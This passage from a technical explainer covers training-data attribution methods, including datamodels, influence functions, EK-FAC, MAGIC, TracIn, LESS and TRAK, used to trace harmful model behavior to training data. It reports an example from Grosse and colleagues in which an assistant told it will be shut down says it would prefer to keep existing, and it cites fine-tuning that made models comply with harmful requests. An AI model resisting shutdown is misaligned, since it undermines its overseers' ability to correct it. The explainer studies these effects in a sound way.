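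*v* = *p*(1 − *p*)/440 + σ²

and the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly 16*v* divided by the square of the difference, plus one or two when the number is small. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per condition to detect 45% against 40% |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 |
| 2 points | 8 |
| 3.3 points | 12 |
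| 5 points | 21 |

A standard deviation of 3.3 points, which corresponds to the two-to-one ratio, requires 12 runs. Paulo and colleagues used 12, but they combined four sets of starting values for the newly added parameters with three data orders. If most of the variation comes from the starting values, their 12 runs provide little more information than four would.

Sampling more answers takes little compute but helps only up to a point. Sampling ten times as many answers per run reduces the number of runs needed from 12 to nine. More runs also don't make up for a narrow set of questions, because they don't test how the model responds to prompts outside the original 44.

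Pairing runs can reduce the noise. In each pair, *LoRIF* trained one run with an example and one without it, using the same starting parameters and data order. It deleted the example from its original batch without shifting the later batches. Pairing helps to the extent that the results of runs with the same seed vary together. Even with pairing, measuring the effects of 50 single examples took 2,550 runs on a training set of only 1,024 passages. Halving the error of such an estimate takes about four times as many runs.

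Few researchers have the resources to do this with large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, used three seeds and noted that even such small comparisons are rare. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, three runs per condition would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring noise by the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. This helps, but it can't replace a second seed when the claim is about the effect of data.

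### When any ten of a hundred documents suffice

Suppose the training data contains 100 stories by people who threw away their blood-pressure tablets and felt wonderful. Suppose also that any ten of these stories are enough to make the model recommend stopping the tablets in 40% of its answers, and that with fewer than ten it never does.

Removing any 90 or fewer of the 100 stories has no effect, because the remaining stories are enough to produce the behavior. Removing 91 or more ends it. An investigator who tested the stories one at a time would find that removing each one had no effect and might conclude that all 100 were harmless, although together they are responsible for every bad answer.

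The effects of removing individual training examples need not add up. Here, removing any one of the 100 examples has no effect, but removing all of them changes the result by 40 points. Bai and Zhi (2026) prove a similar result in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* for a simplified learner that needs only one example from each group of interchangeable examples. If every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out score is exactly zero.

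High-scoring examples can also counteract each other. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) found that removing the two examples with the highest leave-one-out scores changed the test loss less, on average, than removing only the top one.

One alternative is the Shapley value, from game theory. It credits each example with the average change it makes when examples are added to the training data one by one in random order. *Data Shapley* (2019) proposes it as a fairer measure of an example's value than leave-one-out. In the tablet example, the tenth story added causes the entire 40-point change. Each story is equally likely to be the tenth, so each gets 0.4 points of credit, and the credits add up to 40. But an exact calculation can require training a model on every possible subset of the data, and the result doesn't predict the effect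 of a deletion, since deleting a story with 0.4 points of credit still changes nothing.

The practical way for a developer to get rid of the advice is to group similar documents and remove whole groups. If removing half of a group has no effect, the next step is to remove all of it. Redundancy is a realistic concern for harmful data, since Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad advice caused about as much misalignment as the full dataset.

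### Adding back, replacing and relabeling

Removing *S* tests whether it is necessary for the behavior, and adding it to clean data tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite impressions of its influence. Removing ten of the 100 stories has no effect, but adding the same ten to clean data produces the bad advice at its full rate.

A developer can also put *S* back into the filtered data. If removing *S* lowered the harmful rate and restoring it doesn't bring the rate back up, something else probably changed between the runs.

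A replacement test keeps the prompts and changes the responses. For example, the developer keeps 500 medication questions from the fine-tuning data, replaces the bad answers with sound ones, and trains again. The questions and the number of training steps stay the same, so a change in behavior must come from the responses. This rules out the possibility that training on the questions alone caused the behavior.

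But the sound answers are new training data. If the harmful rate falls from 45% to 5%, the bad answers may have caused the behavior, or the sound ones may have suppressed behavior that came from elsewhere. Removing the 500 examples without replacing them helps distinguish these explanations. If the rate stays at 45%, the bad answers weren't necessary for the behavior, and the improvement came from the sound ones.

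Changing labels is an even stronger intervention than removing data, because a relabeled example stops supporting the right answer and starts supporting a wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos in ten categories. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 carefully chosen training photos was enough to make the classifiers get the image wrong. When the researchers gave photos a wrong label instead, 35 were enough.

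Relabeling therefore shows how strongly some examples can influence a model, but not how much its original behavior depended on them. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses is the equivalent in preference training. If swapping a set of pairs makes a blunt model tell every user to see a doctor, that doesn't show that the original pairs had made it blunt.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues found those small sets of photos with a datamodel, a formula that predicts how a model would behave if it trained on any given part of the data. Their version is linear:

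*g*(*S*′) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples *i* in *S*′

Each training example has one weight, θᵢ, and the prediction is a constant plus the weights of the examples that the model trains on. To find the weights, the researchers trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They recorded how strongly each classifier favored the correct label for a test image over the highest-scoring wrong label. They then fitted the weights by regression, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. They used the same classifiers for all 10,000 test images and repeated only the regression for each.

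On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average result of 100 retrained classifiers. The predicted effect of removing a set of photos is the sum of their weights. For sets of 10 to 1,280 photos, chosen in several ways, these sums had a correlation of 0.96 with the effects measured by retraining. The effects of individual photos therefore nearly added up in this case, which is not guaranteed in general.

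Each of these classifiers took only 17 seconds to train, so the whole collection would take about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. If each model took an hour, training them one at a time would take 34 years. Regression gives the right weights when there are enough retrained models, but *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, concludes that producing those models takes a lot of compute.

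The size of the random subsets also matters. In the tablet example, a story makes a difference only in a subset that contains exactly nine of the other 99. In a random half of the data, the chance of this is about 3 in 10¹⁸, so a datamodel fitted to random halves would give all 100 stories a weight of zero. In a random tenth, the chance is 13%, and the stories would have clearly nonzero weights. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels with subsets of several sizes and found that each size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others.

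### The linear datamodeling score

Far fewer models are enough to check scores that come from a cheaper method. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the standard check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets *S*₁ to *S*ₘ of the training data and trains several models on each. For a method that gives example *i* the score τᵢ,

LDS = Spearman correlation, across the subsets, between Σ τᵢ (over the examples in the subset) and the average output of the models trained on it

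The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. An LDS of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order has no relation to the true one. The researcher repeats the calculation for many test examples and averages the results. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets. *LoRIF* also used 100 subsets and trained five small language models from scratch on each, 500 in total. It also tried a substitute that takes a single training step instead of retraining.

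Random variation between runs makes good methods look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this error for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

*R* is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. The median λ was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. With five runs per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.77 on the image task and 0.96 on the language task. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from the repeated runs and correct for it. On their three tasks, their correction matched the accuracy of the usual five-run procedure with two to five times fewer retrainings.

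A high LDS is good evidence for a method but not for a particular deletion. The subsets are random and usually large, often half of the data, while a developer wants to delete a small set chosen for its content. The score also tests only predictions made by adding up the effects of individual examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a method may predict the outcome for every subset correctly and still get a poor LDS if those effects don't add up. In the tablet example, practically every random half contains at least ten of the stories, which is enough for the bad advice to appear at its full rate. The results therefore differ only by noise, and no method could earn a good score by finding the 100 stories.

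## Influence functions as estimates of removal

Nobody can retrain a large model for each of the billions of documents that might have affected its advice about tablets. An influence function estimates the effect of leaving a document out from the existing model alone. It calculates how the model would shift if the document counted very slightly less in training, then assumes that leaving it out altogether would shift the model proportionally further in the same direction.

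*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in statistics and credits Koh and Liang with bringing it to deep learning in 2017.

### From a small change in weight to a score

The derivation starts from parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over *N* training examples:

J(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ L(*z*ᵢ, θ)

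Now give one example *z* some extra weight ε, and let θ*(ε) be the parameters that minimize

J(θ) + ε L(*z*, θ)

If ε is zero, nothing changes. If ε is 1/*N*, the training data effectively contains a second copy of *z*. If ε is −1/*N*, the extra term cancels *z*'s share of the average, which amounts to removing *z*.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(*z*, θ*(ε)) = 0

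Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(*z*, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for the shift in the optimum gives

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*)

The last step goes from parameters to behavior. If *f*(θ) is a number that measures the behavior, the chain rule gives the influence of *z*:

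I(*z*) = d*f*/dε = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(*z*, θ*) is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. Training on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H⁻¹ converts this push into a shift in the parameters. If an example pushes on two parameters with strength 1, and the curvature is 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second, the first shifts by 0.01 and the second by 100, because the rest of the data constrains the first much more tightly. Finally, ∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ picks out the part of the shift that changes the behavior.

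The share of harmful answers is an awkward choice for *f* because measuring it requires sampling answers and judging them, which provides no usable gradient. Researchers usually use the log-probability of a particular answer, or the loss on it. An influence score for the tablet sentence therefore applies only to that sentence. To draw conclusions about bad medical advice in general, the developer has to average over many harmful answers.

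If *f* is the log-probability of a harmful answer, a positive score means that extra weight on the example makes the answer more likely. Removing the example changes *f* by about −I(*z*)/*N*, so the estimated removal effect is

*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *z*) ≈ I(*z*)/*N*

and for a group of examples the scores add up. The sign differs from paper to paper. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the formula by lowering the example's weight, which makes the minus sign disappear. Taking *f* to be the loss on the answer reverses the sign again. A developer who mixed up the conventions would delete the examples that were holding the harmful answer back.

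### The mean of four numbers

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. It is also the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(*x* − θ)² over the four numbers, so we can treat it as a trained model with one parameter. Let *f* be θ.

At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on the number 10 is −(10 − 4) = −6. The Hessian and the gradient of *f* are both 1. The influence of the 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and the estimated shift in the mean from removing it is −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

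The prediction is too small because removing one of the four numbers also removes a quarter of the curvature. With less curvature the optimum moves further, but the formula still uses the curvature of all four numbers. The exact optimum is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), whose slope is 6 at ε = 0 and increases as ε falls to −¼.

For the mean of *N* numbers with *k* of them removed, the predicted shift is always 1 − *k*/*N* of the true one.

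| Numbers in the dataset | Numbers removed | Predicted shift as a share of the true shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9999% |

This error is negligible for one document among billions, but not for a fifth of a fine-tuning dataset. In this case, every group of the same size has the same percentage error, so the formula still ranks the groups correctly. A method can therefore get a good linear datamodeling score, which compares only rankings, even if its estimates of the size of the effect are badly wrong. In a neural network, the curvature differs from example to example, so the ranking can be wrong too.

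The formula fails when data is redundant. Each of the 100 interchangeable stories about tablets gets a score of zero, so the formula wrongly predicts that removing all of them would change nothing.

### What large networks break

The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change is small enough for a linear approximation. Large language models violate the first two conditions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute and avoid overfitting. Many parameter settings also usually fit the data equally well, and the curvature is zero along the directions that connect them, so the Hessian has no inverse. Away from a minimum, some curvatures may also be negative. The third condition holds for the removal of a single document but fails for large groups.

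The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to the curvature that is never negative, and the damping term λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With a damping of 0.1, the shift of 0.01 in the two-parameter example stays almost the same, while the shift of 100 falls to about 9. This makes the calculation stable, but the scores now depend on the researcher's choice of λ.

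### EK-FAC and the 52-billion-parameter model

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix still has a trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at one of its outputs. If inputs and output gradients vary independently, two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices describe the whole block, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do. The two matrices have two million entries in total, and inverting them gives the inverse of the block.

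The method described so far is K-FAC. Its independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC keeps the directions that the two matrices identify but measures the curvature along each of the million directions from data. Damping then adds λ to each measurement. The researcher does this only once and can reuse the result for every behavior, whereas the older LiSSA algorithm requires a new calculation for each behavior, often with thousands of steps.

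Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had about 300 million. In one example, an AI assistant is told that its experiment is over and that it will be shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing" under their own authority. For the largest model, the most influential passages shared little wording with the reply. The top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

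If these estimates are right, a word search becomes a worse guide to influence as models grow. For some analyses, Grosse and colleagues first filtered the data with TF-IDF, a word-overlap score similar to BM25, because computing a gradient for every training passage would have taken too long. They acknowledge that this filter favors passages with matching words. For the other analyses, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages per query, which is only a fraction of the data.

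A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing that order reduced its influence to nearly zero. BM25, which ignores word order, would give both versions the same score.

Influence scores for single passages were small. A score of 0.1 means adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 1.1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

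Nobody retrained these models to check the scores. The scores also describe pretrained models, whereas the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant. The scores concern how the pretrained model became able to write such a reply, and fine-tuning may have had more to do with why the assistant gave it.

### Fragile, or estimating something else

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on image classifiers and found them fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. The accuracy of the estimates also depended on training settings and the choice of test images.

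Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates are accurate, but for something other than retraining. They identified five reasons for the mismatch. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. If the network was only partly trained, retraining also changes it by training it further. The other two reasons are errors in the estimate itself, caused by the straight-line approximation and by inverting the curvature matrix only roughly. For most networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences.

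The quantity that the formula does estimate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θˢ for the parameters at the point where training stopped, it consists of the parameters θ that minimize

(1/*N*) Σ D(prediction for *z*ᵢ under θ, prediction for *z*ᵢ under θˢ) + ε L(*z*, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far a prediction has moved from the trained model's prediction. For the wellness blog, with ε at −1/*N*, the formula describes a model that gets worse at predicting the blog while its parameters and its predictions on the training data stay as close as possible to what they were. This is like making an existing model forget the blog, which differs from retraining a model without it.

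Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with both quantities on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured how well the predicted changes in test loss correlated with the actual ones:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
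| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

This is a good defense of the algorithm. Bae and colleagues point out that some uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't require an exact prediction of retraining. But a developer who deletes data and retrains needs to know about the retrained model, and on that point the table supports the critics. Grosse and colleagues, who validated EK-FAC against the PBRF, acknowledge that they did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large changes, such as a model forming a new internal mechanism. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, accordingly treats a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight rather than as a direct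 prediction of retraining.

The middle columns of the table are also noisy. With 20 examples, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noise explains much of the poor record on single examples, because removing one example changes a model far less than retraining it with a different seed does. Suppose that removing one document lowers the harmful rate by 0.01 percentage points and that runs vary as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Detecting the change would take about 2.6 million runs per condition. Even a perfect estimate would correlate poorly with the result of a single retraining. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined the procedures researchers had used to validate the estimates.

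Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose estimating the whole distribution of retrained models instead. They train several models on all the data, then shift each one by its estimated response to removing an example. The shifted models are approximate samples of the models that training without that example would produce. On MNIST, this method correctly identified examples whose removal made training results more consistent from run to run.

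They also prove that the formula doesn't need a single best set of parameters. If the training steps shrink gradually and the model settles into any one of many minima, then under some further technical conditions the exact effect of a small weight change approaches the influence formula, apart from movement along flat directions. In a small regression task that predicted the strength of concrete, the exact effects and the formula's estimates correlated at about 0.9 late in training. The proof makes the method better justified, but it still assumes that training goes on long enough, and the experiments involved only small networks.

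### Searching for harmful fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tried the method on a problem much closer to the developer's. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the harmless data alone, and about 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture.

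The next test measured how often the training example with the highest influence score for a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half of the data was harmful, influence functions picked a harmful example at least 82% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and between 10% and 21% for Mistral. Picking at random would find a harmful example 8% of the time. In one case, Llama 2 gave instructions for insider trading, and the example with the highest score was about recycling paper. A simple comparison of the models' internal activations picked a harmful example at least 96% of the time.

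Li and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the curvature of a large fine-tuned model tends to be close to zero in most directions, so even a little damping makes the correction almost the same in every direction and therefore ineffective. For example, with curvatures of 0.001 and 0.00001, a damping of 0.1 would turn two equal pushes into shifts of 9.9 and 10. Second, they found that the scores were unstable as training went on. Third, they suggest that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance. This third explanation is the weakest, because the influence formula uses the direction of the shift as well as its length, and two equally long shifts can have very different effects.

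The experiments tested DataInf and LiSSA, not EK-FAC, and only on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They mostly measured whether the methods found examples of the right kind, not what happened when examples were removed. The results are a strong reason for caution about those methods, but they don't settle the question for EK-FAC.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first used retraining to confirm that models had learned aGPT-2-scale property from particular sentences. They removed every training sentence that contained a property, such as the grammar of "the boy hurt himself", or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and then checked whether influence functions, including K-FAC, gave the sentences high scores.

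The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property itself, and their relevance varied with the property, the model size and the method. A high score for a document about something else is therefore not necessarily a mistake. For example, the car repair threads that made a model overconfident should get a high score. Finding out whether such a document matters requires removing it as well.

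### Replacing the Hessian with random samples

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the curvature matrix. They add noise to the parameters of a trained model thousands of times, keeping them in a region where the training loss is low. For each noisy version, they record the loss on a training example and the measured behavior. The predicted change in the behavior if the example is removed is

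Cov( L(*z*, θ), *f*(θ) )

where Cov is the covariance across the noisy versions. If the harmful answer tends to be less likely whenever the model predicts the blog badly, the covariance is negative, and removing the blog should make the answer less likely.

In the example of the mean, θ would scatter around 4 with a variance of ¼. Its covariance with the loss on the number 10 is −6 × ¼ = −1.5, the same prediction as before. For well-behaved models, the two methods agree to a first approximation. The Bayesian version also works when the Hessian has no inverse, and it covers every kind of layer, including those EK-FAC leaves out.

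Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian version by retraining an image classifier with about two million parameters on random subsets of its data. Its linear datamodeling scores were about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher with small datasets and slightly lower with large ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small model. On the largest language models tested, which had billions of parameters, the Bayesian version was about 100 times faster, but that comparison covered only 400 training passages and involved no retraining. Each noisy copy of the model has to process every candidate passage, so with 2,000 copies the method suits a short list of passages better than a whole corpus.

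### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* uses the original definition and computes the derivative exactly. It treats the training run as a function of the training examples' weights. Starting from the measured behavior of the final model, it works backward through every training step and adds up how much each example's weight contributed. It needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that one backward pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset.

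*MAGIC* reports linear datamodeling scores of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with LoRA, after removing a random 1% of the data and retraining. The best earlier method scored 0.25 on the classifier, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. The comparison disadvantages EK-FAC because *MAGIC* predicts the result of one particular run, with fixed starting parameters and data order, while other methods are designed to predict an average over runs.

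The scores fell when *MAGIC* removed 20% of the data. Computing the derivative exactly doesn't prevent this, because the derivative gives a straight-line estimate and the true effect of removal is curved. For example, removing the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 shifts the mean by −2, but the exact derivative predicts −1.5.

Each quantity measured takes about as much computation as three to five training runs. A developer could reduce the total by averaging over many harmful answers to get a single quantity. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the data have predictable effects, and many standard procedures are not. Starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps can fix this, but the data used in those steps gets no score.

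Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested *MAGIC* over full pretraining runs. They trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then used *MAGIC* to predict how well the models would solve a new type of problem. The calculation failed for a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps. The running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward through training. At 0.5%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the whole run, but a standard 32-bit number can hold only about 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores were not valid numbers. Capping the derivative prevented this, but the resulting scores of 0.22 and 0.17, from two seeds, were no better than chance.

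The method worked very well over short stretches of training, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 on four windows of 100 steps each in a model with 152 million parameters. But it scores only the data inside each window, so it can't trace a behavior to a page the model was trained on much earlier.

The rankings also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same pieces of text correlated with the old one at no more than 0.09. A developer who deletes the top-ranked text and retrains with a new seed would be relying on a ranking for a different run. Estimates may vary less between fine-tuning runs, since Paulo and colleagues' estimates agreed fairly well between runs that began from the same pretrained model.

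The type of text did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared more than twice as often as expected among the 5% of texts scored most helpful, and equally often among the 5% scored most harmful. Lee and colleagues then deleted each type separately and continued training from a point where the skill was just appearing. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after an equally large random deletion. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126.

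The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of that result. Even so, the scores of individual worked examples averaged almost zero, so adding up the scores would have suggested that removing all the examples would barely hurt the model's performance.

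## Gradient and activation similarity scores

An influence function multiplies the gradient for a training example, an inverse curvature matrix, and the gradient for a harmful answer. Training already computes gradients, but the matrix is hard to compute. Several scores that take less computation omit the matrix or shrink it. They measure how similarly the training example and the harmful answer would change the model's parameters.

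### TracIn: adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which tracks how each example changes the loss during training instead of estimating what would happen if the example were removed. Suppose a model trains on one example at a time. Each time it trains on the wellness blog, its loss on the tablet sentence changes a little, and TracIn credits that change to the blog. Over the whole run, the credits of all the examples add up to exactly the total fall in the loss on that sentence.

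Measuring the loss after every step would be impractical. But a training step on *z* moves the parameters by −η∇L(*z*, θ), so it lowers the loss on a target *q* by about η times the dot product of the two gradients, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For a small digit classifier, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. TracIn computes it only at a few saved checkpoints θᵢ:

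TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(*z*, θᵢ) · ∇L(*q*, θᵢ)

This method drops the inverse Hessian and doesn't account for how the rest of training would have gone without *z*, but it is easy to implement and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. In Garima and colleagues' digit test, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out.

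TracIn treats redundant data differently than an influence function does. If the training data contains 100 interchangeable stories about throwing away tablets, each story can get a similar positive score, as long as at least one checkpoint was saved before the model had fully learned the advice. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is if the aim is to find all the stories. But the scores don't predict the effect of removing stories, because deleting half of them would still change nothing.

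### A pill story and a fishing catalog

Suppose a model has two parameters, one that affects how it writes English in general and one that affects what it writes about medication. The gradient of its loss on the tablet sentence is (3, 4). The gradient is (1, 2) on a short post by a man who threw away his pills and (20, 0) on a very long fishing catalog.

The dot product with the tablet sentence is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 for the post and 3 × 20 = 60 for the catalog. The catalog scores much higher, although it has nothing to do with medication.

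Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions count:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The post now scores 11 / (5 × 2.24) = 0.98 and the catalog 60 / (5 × 20) = 0.60.

Long documents can have large gradients because a document's gradient combines one gradient per token. If the loss is a sum over tokens, 400 token gradients of equal length in unrelated directions have a sum about 20 times as long as each one. If they all point the same way, as they might in repetitive text, the sum is 400 times as long. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, summed over tokens and found that unnormalized scores often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

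If the loss is an average over tokens, the bias instead favors short examples, because their gradients are larger. Averaging 400 token gradients that point in unrelated directions gives a gradient about a twentieth as long as a single token's. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) averaged over tokens in *LESS* and found that the dot product heavily favored short examples. A developer who doesn't check whether the software averages the loss could mistake either bias for a finding about the data.

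Cosine similarity doesn't completely solve the problem of repetition, because repeating a phrase also makes the gradient's direction more consistent. When one of Chang and colleagues' models gave the wrong answer that the word "Présent" is English, the third-ranked document for this mistake was a page that repeated a notice about which languages an entry was available in. Chang and colleagues suspect that many loosely relevant statements in one passage can add up to a high score.

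Ignoring the size of the gradient also has a drawback. Under plain gradient descent, one step on the catalog would lower the loss on the tablet sentence more than one step on the post. A cosine can rank documents, but it doesn't estimate how large an effect each one has, so there is no good reason to expect the cosines of a group of documents to add up to the effect of removing the group.

### LESS: following the optimizer

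Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient. Adam moves each parameter in proportion to *m*/√*v*, so parameters whose gradients are usually large don't take correspondingly large steps, and the overall update doesn't point straight down the gradient.

LESS uses Γ(*z*, θ), the step that Adam would take on the training example, in place of the example's gradient:

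LESS(*z*, *q*) = Σ η̄ᵢ cos( ∇L(*q*, θᵢ), Γ(*z*, θᵢ) )

Here η̄ᵢ is the average step size during the *i*th pass through the data. The formula still has no Hessian, but it matches how the model trains more closely than TracIn does.

Xia and colleagues designed LESS to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. They first trained briefly on a random 5% of the data, using LoRA's small set of added parameters, to obtain checkpoints and Adam's running averages. They then scored about 270,000 examples, and models trained on the top-scoring 5% often did better than models trained on all of them. These experiments tested the effect of training on selected data, but for adding useful skills rather than removing harmful behavior.

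### TRAK: compressing the gradients

The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, too much to store for every document. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of *k* numbers. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the full gradients.

For two gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√*k*. LESS uses 8,192 numbers, which gives an error of about 0.011, and 65,536 numbers would give about 0.004. These errors are small, but in a search of hundreds of millions of documents, the highest-scoring unrelated ones would reach a cosine of around 0.02 by chance, even with 65,536 numbers.

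*TRAK* uses the projected gradients to bring back a small version of the curvature matrix. Let φ(*z*) be the projected gradient of the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer for *z*, and let Φ be the table of these gradients for all training examples. For a single trained model, the score is

TRAK(*z*, *q*) = φ(*q*)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(*z*) (1 − *p*(*z*))

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of the correct answer. The factor 1 − *p*(*z*) turns the gradient of the log-odds into the gradient of the loss, apart from its sign. The formula is therefore an influence function with a *k* by *k* matrix in place of the Hessian. It assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its parameters near their trained values. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. On image classifiers and the small language model BERT, it predicted retraining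 about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the compute on average.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyzed TRAK's approximations mathematically in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They found that the linear assumption and the projection can both cause large errors, so the exact ranking may be wrong, but that highly influential examples remain distinguishable from barely influential ones. This supports using TRAK to draw up a shortlist, but not treating the tenth example on the list as more influential than the twentieth. The main proofs assume there are fewer parameters than training examples, which is rarely true when a developer fine-tunes a large model.

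### TrackStar: combining the corrections

Chang and colleagues combined most of these ideas in TrackStar:

G(*z*) = R^(−1/2) P ( ∇L(*z*, θ) / √V )

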